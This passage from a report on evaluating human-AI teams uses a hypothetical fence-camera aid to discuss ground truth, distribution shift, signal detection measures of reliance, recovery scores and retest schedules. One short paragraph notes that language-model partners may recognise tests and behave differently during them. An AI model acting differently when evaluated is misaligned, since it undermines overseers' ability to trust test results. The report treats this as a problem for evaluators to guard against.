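SAGAT, acceptance trials and comparisons with an expert's map or network all need someone to supply the right answers. For the fence, the test team can do this by staging intrusions at recorded times. If the team asks an expert to review the images afterwards, any mistakes the expert makes will carry over into the scores.

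Suppose the expert is no better than the operator at night and gets 45 of the 50 images right. The new aid gets all 50 right, but the expert would mark it wrong on the five he misjudged, so it would score 45. An operator who made the same five mistakes as the expert would score 50. Once the aid is better than the expert, an evaluator who relies on expert opinion has the same problem as Bainbridge's operator, who had to check a computer that made better decisions than he did.

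Experts may also disagree about which situations should count, even when the right answer for each one is known. In the grid experiment, a formula gave the exact score of every version on every grid. When an update had improved the agent, participants who watched both versions on the grid they had corrected chose the better version for that grid 90 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for those who watched on the grid where the versions differed most. The second group judged better across all 18 grids. Which group understood the update better therefore depends on whether the evaluator cares about one grid or all 18. At the fence, the new aid is better at night and overall, but worse by day.

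Some partners give advice that nobody can judge right or wrong at the time. Dstl's triage trial used cases with no correct answer, and people may be able to judge a planning aid's advice only after the operation. Even then, other factors will also have affected the result. Jones and colleagues suggest that prompt, unambiguous feedback like that in their first experiment may be the exception in ordinary use. If so, their second experiment is the better guide to what operators will do.

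### The same behaviour in service

Acceptance trials and simulator studies rely on the partner behaving in service as it did in the test. A frozen aid can treat each image exactly as it did in the test and still perform differently overall, because the mix of images changes. In June, when 70 of every 100 images might be taken in daylight and 30 at night, the old aid would get 94 right and the new one about 89. In December, with the proportions reversed, the old aid would get 86 right and the new one about 95. A supplier who tested in December would therefore conclude that the new aid was better than the old one, while a base that took delivery in June would conclude that it was worse.

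A system that does well in tests can also fail in real conditions. The National Academies review cites a study by Beede and colleagues of an AI system that detects diabetic eye disease. The system was about as accurate as human specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand because of environmental problems that became apparent only there. The committee also warns of concept drift, in which the world changes until the patterns a model learned no longer hold. In 2022 it found that the US Department of Defense had no system for regularly checking for such drift.

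A person and an AI that complement each other well on one subject may not do so on another. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tested formulas for combining expert and AI predictions on topics not used to fit them. On one set of forecasting questions, changes in performance sometimes coincided with large changes in the relationship between the two sets of predictions, though not consistently. A trial of the guard and the camera against intruders on foot may therefore be a poor guide to how they will cope with small drones.

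A partner built on a large language model could also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Needham and colleagues (2025) found that some frontier models could often distinguish transcripts of evaluations from those of ordinary use.

### Usable displays of wrong judgements

Interface assessment covers whether people can read a display, find the right control and understand messages. It remains necessary, because a correct label is no use to a guard who cannot read it in the dark. But the update in the day and night case leaves the screen unchanged, including the wording, size and position of the labels, so an assessor who inspected the new release could properly pass it.

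The grid experiment shows how far satisfaction with an interface can differ from its usefulness. Participants who watched the two versions on the familiar grid gave the demonstrations an average satisfaction rating of 4.98, and those who watched on the most revealing grid gave 4.90, a difference that was not statistically significant. The second group was far better at rejecting harmful updates (73 per cent against 42 per cent). Solomon and colleagues also found that participants thought the familiar grid better showed how their corrections had changed the agent.

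Displaying more information about the aid's reasoning does not necessarily help. In a face-matching experiment reported in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, some participants saw the AI's similarity score for two faces as well as its decision on whether they matched. They relied on the AI more but were not much better at catching its mistakes, although a designer might reasonably have expected the score to warn them when the decision was uncertain. The people and the AI together did no better than the AI alone.

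A more natural interface can make wrong advice more harmful. In their third experiment, Jones and colleagues compared a conversation with a one-line hint that stated an answer. On the final question, where the AI was always wrong and the students had started out confident and right, the conversation persuaded 42 per cent of them and the hint 17 per cent. An interface assessor might well have rated the conversation higher, since it let people ask questions and get reasons.

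An assessment of the display therefore cannot replace a test of the judgements it presents. The National Academies committee describes a questionnaire that measures whether people feel they understand an AI's explanations, and a separate measure of explanation quality that builds on SAGAT. A clear explanation of a wrong label could score highly on the questionnaire. A SAGAT-style question could reveal the error if it was about what was at the fence and not only what the screen showed.

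### Measuring the person, the partner or the team

Specialists who accept this evidence can still disagree about the older scales. One position is that the scales remain valid because they measure the person. On this view, the unchanged workload score in the day and night case is correct because the operator is not working harder, but it is not evidence that the team still works. The scales also detect harm that an accuracy score would miss. If a new release found more intruders by raising twice as many alarms, a guard might keep up for a week before his performance fell, but his workload ratings would rise sooner.

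The National Academies committee partly supports this position. It says measures of workload and situation awareness "continue to be relevant" to human-AI teams, and cites a review by Endsley that found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance. But the committee describes these measures as validated with automation. A scale can still measure workload properly and be a poor basis for deciding whether to accept a new release.

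Others would keep the scales and add to them, which is closer to the committee's view. An operator's expectations of a fixed machine soon settle, but expectations of a learned partner need to be measured again. The committee lists newer measures of trust, people's mental models of an AI and the quality of its explanations. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) similarly argues that trust surveys designed for human teams or for automation may miss what is particular to teams that include autonomous agents.

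An experimenter could ask the operator at the fence to predict which labels would be right. He would expect all 50 day labels to be right and be wrong about eight, which would expose the problem directly. A trust rating might stay level, as his workload did. The choice of added measures therefore matters, and the committee found that new methods were appearing before anyone had established which were reliable and valid. Its 2022 review summarises expert judgement and reports no new experiments, but more recent results in which ratings did not change give the same reason for caution.

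The third position is that evaluators should measure the team's interaction instead. *New Frontiers in Human-Agent Team Modeling and Evaluation* (2025), a panel at the meeting of the American Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, started from the claim that traditional approaches no longer capture how people and AI work together. The day and night case supports this. The aid has improved and the operator has not changed, so testing either one alone would find no decline, even though the two together lose eight images.

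*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) measures the combination of person and AI in a question-answering game. It traces each decision from the person's first guess, through any switch to an AI's answer, to the result. The teams were right 81.7 per cent of the time, compared with little more than a third for people alone and about three quarters for the best AI on each team. The tracing also separates good switches from bad ones, in which someone gave up a right answer for a wrong one. Applied to the fence, the method would show correctly accepted labels falling from 50 to 42 and wrongly accepted ones rising from none to eight.

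Interaction measures can also detect gradual changes in people's behaviour. The National Academies review cites a 2018 study by McNeese and colleagues in which an AI volunteered less information than its human teammates. Over time the humans also volunteered less, and the team's co-ordination worsened. A workload scale might have shown only a drop in workload.

But the committee notes that many team measures use the pattern of communication more than its content. At the fence, the pattern is the same before and after the update, with 50 labels accepted and 50 images checked. An evaluator who counted only these exchanges would miss the decline, as would one who relied on workload.

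The interaction view best explains why the team fell to 87, but a project could adopt it and still miss the fall. Three methods could reveal it: asking the operator factual questions, which measures the person; asking him to make predictions about the aid, which measures his expectations; and tracing decisions, which measures the team. All three require an evaluator who knows what was in the day images. A project that cannot find this out for even a sample of the images is unlikely to notice the lost eight, whichever view it takes.

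## How to evaluate a partner that changes

A trial could have detected the team's decline in the day and night case by comparing the right scores in the right order. Researchers have tried most of the steps such a trial needs, but usually only one or two at a time and seldom with service personnel.

### The order of the trial

For the fence camera, a trial could run as follows:

1. Record the version under test, including the model's release number, its settings and the screen on which guards see its labels.
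2. Score the guards without the aid, the aid without the guards, and the two together, on comparable sets of images whose content the test team knows.
3. Repeat the joint sessions until the scores level off.
4. Introduce a change, such as a new release, the first snow of winter or a different stretch of fence, while some guards carry on without it.
5. Keep scoring until the results settle again, and note how far they fell and how long they took to recover.

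The settings belong in the record because a supplier can change an aid's behaviour without retraining it. If someone lowers the threshold at which the camera raises an alarm, the same model will detect more intruders but also raise more false alarms about deer.

A single session is not enough because, according to Biswas and colleagues, people's reliance on an AI shifts as they watch it succeed and fail. The guards who carry on without the change in step 4 show how far practice alone would have moved scores. Bansal and colleagues had a similar group in their game with Marvin, so they could attribute the other players' losses to the update.

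### Why the trial needs both solo scores

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that used the same design for several tasks, two of which had very different results.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

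In the hotel task, people working with the AI scored 14 percentage points higher than people alone, but the AI's solo score shows that they made its answers worse. The person's solo score is likewise needed to tell whether the AI contributed anything to the 90 per cent on birds.

The hotel pattern was more common. Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, measuring effects in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination tended to do better than the stronger partner alone when that partner was the person, and worse when it was the AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappeared in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone, so it might have been specific to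 older systems.

Later evidence makes that less likely. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers and almost no overlap with the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 comparisons, because most experiments didn't measure the AI alone. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. A camera that only labels images would fall outside this analysis, so the 2024 results, which came mostly from older kinds of AI, are a closer match for it.

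These are averages over very different tasks, and some teams do beat both partners working alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who managed stock with a language model's help scored 0.534, against 0.484 for the better of the person and the model working separately. All three arrangements also used a conventional stock-control algorithm. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AIs that were each correct 66 per cent of the time, and found that people were more likely to beat both solo scores when the AI's stated confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones.

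A guard may have to stay even if he lowers the camera's score, because the Ministry requires people to remain accountable for what the system does. Evaluators can use the camera's solo score to measure how much accuracy is lost by involving him, and break the results down by type of image to find where he wrongly overrules it. It is also worth retesting the guard alone every year or so, because a fall in his score would mean that he is losing, as Bainbridge predicted, the skill he would need when the camera fails.

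A test team can also use solo scores to estimate how a different division of work would perform. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) used them in *Beyond AI advice* to simulate an arrangement in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and a second person settles any disagreement. Across ten datasets, this arrangement was right about 4.5 percentage points more often than people who received the AI's advice directly. However, it needed the second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, so it would not suit a base with only one guard on duty at night.

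### Measuring reliance

A team score does not show how a guard uses the aid's advice. Suppose the aid labels 60 images as "person" or "no person" and is right about 40 of them. The guard accepts 36 of the 40 correct labels and 8 of the 20 wrong ones, so his acceptance rates are 0.90 and 0.40.

Signal detection theory, which models how an observer picks out a signal from noise, turns these rates into two separate quantities. The correct labels are the signal, H is the rate at which he accepts them, and F is the rate at which he accepts wrong ones. The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.40) is −0.25.

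Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F) = 1.28 − (−0.25) ≈ 1.53

Criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)] ≈ −0.51

Sensitivity is how well he tells correct labels from wrong ones. It would be zero if he accepted both equally often. The criterion is his general tendency to accept or reject labels, whether or not they are correct. Zero means he leans neither way, a positive value means he leans towards rejecting, and his −0.51 means he leans towards accepting.

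Each image has only two possible labels, so the first guard is right when he accepts a correct label or rejects a wrong one, which gives 36 + 12 = 48 images. A second guard who accepts 32 correct labels and 4 wrong ones also gets 48 right. His sensitivity is slightly higher, at 1.68, and his criterion is zero. He accepts half as many wrong labels as the first guard but overrules twice as many correct ones, and the team score does not show this difference.

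Which guard the base should prefer depends on what each mistake costs. For a given sensitivity, the criterion that costs least is:

Best c = ln[(wrong labels × cost of accepting one) ÷ (correct labels × cost of rejecting one)] ÷ d′

If both mistakes are equally serious, the first guard's best criterion is ln(20 ÷ 40) ÷ 1.53, or −0.45, so his lean is about right. If accepting a wrong label is four times as serious as rejecting a correct one, his best criterion is +0.45 and he is much too trusting. The best criterion also changes when the aid does. If a release labelled 50 of the 60 images correctly and both mistakes were equally serious, the best criterion would be about −1.05, and a guard who carried on as before would overrule the aid too often.

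Berger and colleagues applied these measures to real decisions, on subjects from skin cancer to faked videos. When the AI disagreed with their own judgement, people adopted its answer in only 34 per cent of the cases where it was right, and kept their own in 80 per cent of the cases where it was wrong. Those pooled rates give a sensitivity of roughly 0.43 and a criterion of roughly +0.63. On average, these people were poor at telling good advice from bad. They were also too reluctant to take advice, since the AI was right 77 per cent of the time overall.

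The restriction to disagreements also matters at the fence, because a guard who accepts the label "person" when he could already see a person has not relied on the label. A trial can separate reliance from agreement by having him record his own judgement before the label appears, at least for a sample of images, although this may make him look more carefully than he would at work.

Small samples are the main weakness. Eight acceptances out of 20 are compatible with a true rate between about 22 and 61 per cent. A guard who accepts all 40 correct labels has a rate of 1, for which z is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a standard correction, adding 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total, which turns 40 out of 40 into 0.988.

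### Asking what the machine will do next

In a prediction test, the guard sees an image without its label and says what the aid will call it. Evaluators score the prediction against the aid's output, so the test works even when nobody knows what was at the fence. For the same reason, it cannot detect a mistake that the guard and the aid share. If both mistake a crawling man for plastic, the guard's prediction will be scored as correct.

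*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos et al., 2026) reports a large test of this kind, with 1,250 people and 25 algorithms for ranking social media posts. Each participant saw a feed ranked by one algorithm, with no explanation, and then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. People predicted well when the algorithm followed a single idea that they recognised and applied in the same way as the algorithm. If any of these conditions failed, their predictions were close to chance. People could predict some algorithms built on large language models but not some that only counted words.

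This is encouraging for learned partners, because a guard may be able to predict what a camera will report even if nobody understands how it works. "Person" is a single, familiar idea. The difficult images are those on which the camera's idea of a person differs from the guard's, such as the crawling man, so the test needs plenty of them. A random sample would contain few, and a guard could score well on it by always predicting the most common label.

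People may also expect too much of a machine. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), people who had written a chatbot's standing instructions expected it to show desirable traits more strongly, and undesirable ones less strongly, than it did. Popowski and colleagues note that predicting an AI's behaviour differs from detecting its errors, so a good prediction score cannot replace the reliance measures.

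### Measuring interaction and recovery

Some researchers measure how the team communicates while it works. They follow the theory of interactive team cognition, which holds that a team's thinking lies in its co-ordination, as summarised in *A Methodological Framework to Study Change in Team Cognition*. Much of the evidence comes from a simulator at Arizona State University in which a navigator, a pilot and a photographer fly a drone past a series of targets and communicate by text.

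*The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (2019) reviews three experiments, all with students. The researchers recorded when each team member sent a message and calculated how much the pattern repeated, from 0 per cent (never) to 100 per cent (perfectly). In the second experiment, the pilot was a student, a software agent or a trained experimenter. Teams with the software agent had a rigid pattern, teams of students had a less stable one, and teams with the experimenter fell in between. The teams with the experimenter performed best. Moderate flexibility may have helped them, but the experimenter was also a more expert pilot than any student.

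Grimm, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience*, used the same simulator to measure recovery from failures of the automation and of the supposedly autonomous pilot, whom an experimenter played. They scored efficiency at each target by starting from 1,000 and deducting the seconds spent there, with a further 200 points off for a bad or missed photograph. Their recovery score is:

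Recovery = efficiency at the next target − efficiency at the target where the failure occurred

A team whose efficiency goes from 500 to 900 scores 400. A team that the failure barely affects, going from 880 to 900, scores 20, but so does a poor team that goes from 500 to 520. An evaluator therefore has to report both efficiencies as well as the difference.

Grimm and colleagues also tracked 39 signals from messages, controls and the aircraft every second to time how quickly the team reorganised itself. In both experiments, this timing correlated with efficiency and the recovery score, but less consistently with performance over the whole mission. This method can only measure a response to a failure the team notices. After a silent update like the one in the day and night case, the guard would not reorganise anything, and the lack of response could be mistaken for resilience.

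The simplest way to measure recovery at the fence is to track the team's accuracy over successive blocks of images. Suppose a guard and his aid average 47 right out of 50 before an update, then score 41, 43, 46 and 47 in the four blocks after it. They return to their old level in the fourth block, having got 11 fewer images right than they would have at their old average. The old level may be too low a target if the new aid can score 48 by itself.

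A test team can also create other disruptions deliberately. *Understanding and Modeling Teams As Dynamical Systems* recommends unexpected ones, such as cutting a communication link, to make teams practise new ways of co-ordinating. In a trial, the test team could cut the guard's intercom in the same week as an update, but only after testing each change separately. Otherwise, it would not know which one had caused a drop in performance.

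### Where the older measures still help

Workload ratings help evaluators choose between two arrangements with the same accuracy and interpret communication data. *Two Many Cooks* (2021) summarises research on human crews, which found that teams communicate differently when their workload changes. A guard who stops querying the aid may therefore trust it more or may be too busy to ask. The drone experiments collected NASA workload ratings alongside their newer measures.

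The joint sessions should include SAGAT-style questions about what is at the fence. SART is also worth adding to identify guards who are confident but wrong.

Physiological measures are best kept for checking whether the guard is still fit to do the job in the tenth hour of a night shift, when asking him for a rating might make him more alert. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) proposes such monitoring to detect whether operators are still "functional". *Bio-behavioral Team Dynamics Measurement System* (2025) describes a DARPA programme that combines brain, heart, breathing, eye-tracking and speech data to measure how a team adapts to a disruption during training. None of these signals shows whether a label was right, so they should not be used to decide whether a release is acceptable.

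### Retests for three kinds of partner

| Partner | What can change after the trial | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | The weather, the intruders, the guards and the equipment around the model | Score the aid on fresh images each season; repeat the joint sessions if its score or the guards' job changes |
| Periodic releases | All of these, and the model on known dates | Run both versions on the same images; test guards where the versions differ; repeat the full trial if dangerous errors increase |
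| Learning in use | All of these, and the model at any time, partly because of the guards | Save copies at fixed intervals and test each as a release; exchange copies between groups of guards |

For a periodic release, the test team can compare the versions overnight without involving any guards. For the winter release, this would identify the fifteen clips of crawling men labelled as plastic. The team could mix these with 45 correctly labelled clips and show all 60 to each of twelve guards. At one clip a minute, this would take each guard an hour and give the team 180 decisions on the errors that matter most. If the guards accepted the wrong labels, the base should reject the release. If they caught the errors, that would be weaker evidence in the release's favour, because seeing so many errors would probably make them warier than usual.

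Suppliers can also make retests easier by training new versions to keep what the old one got right. Bansal and colleagues did this by adding a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

Training loss = ordinary loss + λ × penalty for errors on cases the old version got right

A larger λ gives more weight to avoiding new errors. In the simulations, some extra compatibility caused little loss of accuracy, but requiring more eventually made the new version less accurate. The method also assumes that the old version's successes are the ones the guards depend on.

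A camera that learns in use has no releases, so the project has to create them by saving a copy regularly, such as every month. In December, the project could test guards who have used the camera since June and guards who are new to it, with both groups using the June and December copies. If both groups do worse with the December copy, the software has deteriorated. If the experienced guards do worse than the new ones with the June copy but not with the December copy, they have adapted to the camera as it changed. The test images must never enter the camera's training, and the base needs to be able to restore an earlier copy.

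Solomon and colleagues' grid experiment shows why that last safeguard matters. One group was told only that the agent had changed in response to their corrections, and the new version took over automatically. Only 65 per cent of these updates improved the agent's average score across the 18 grids. The group's final agents scored 8.1 on average. Participants who saw the two versions where they differed most, and could refuse the new one, finished with agents that averaged 9.8. The experimenters chose each update from a set of ready-made agents, so a system that actually learned from its users might do better or worse.

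### Practical objections

Qualified operators are scarce, and a project may get only a dozen for a few days, but it can ask each of them for many decisions. Berger and colleagues analysed one dataset in which ten colonoscopy experts each judged 504 cases. This gives a precise result for those ten people but a much less certain one for other experts. If one guard in ten accepts every label, a trial with twelve guards has a 28 per cent chance of including none of them. The best remedy is to test most of the guards who will use the system at a particular base, since the whole group may be small enough to make this possible, and to report each guard's results separately within the test team.

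Guards also improve with practice, which could hide the harm done by an update. New sets of images, matched for difficulty, prevent them from remembering answers. If there are too few guards for a separate group without the update, the team can give it to half of them after the third session and the other half after the fifth. A drop in performance that follows the update in both halves is hard to attribute to practice or one bad night.

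The base can keep costs down by running the cheapest tests first. Every release gets the overnight comparison, most get the one-hour test with guards, and few need the full trial. The one-hour test can double as training, since guards have to practise with unusual cases anyway. The images cost the most because someone has to stage the intrusions, but the base can reuse them. It should withhold some from the supplier, who might otherwise tune the software to the test, and replace others as the seasons and the threats change.

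Results that expire with the next version are harder to deal with. The base should label each result with the version and conditions it applies to. It can reuse the images, the procedure and, for a while, the guards' solo scores. After several releases, it will also know how much a typical update changes the team's performance and can plan the next test accordingly. If releases still arrive faster than anyone can test them, the base should skip some and keep the version its guards know, but the contract must allow it to refuse updates.
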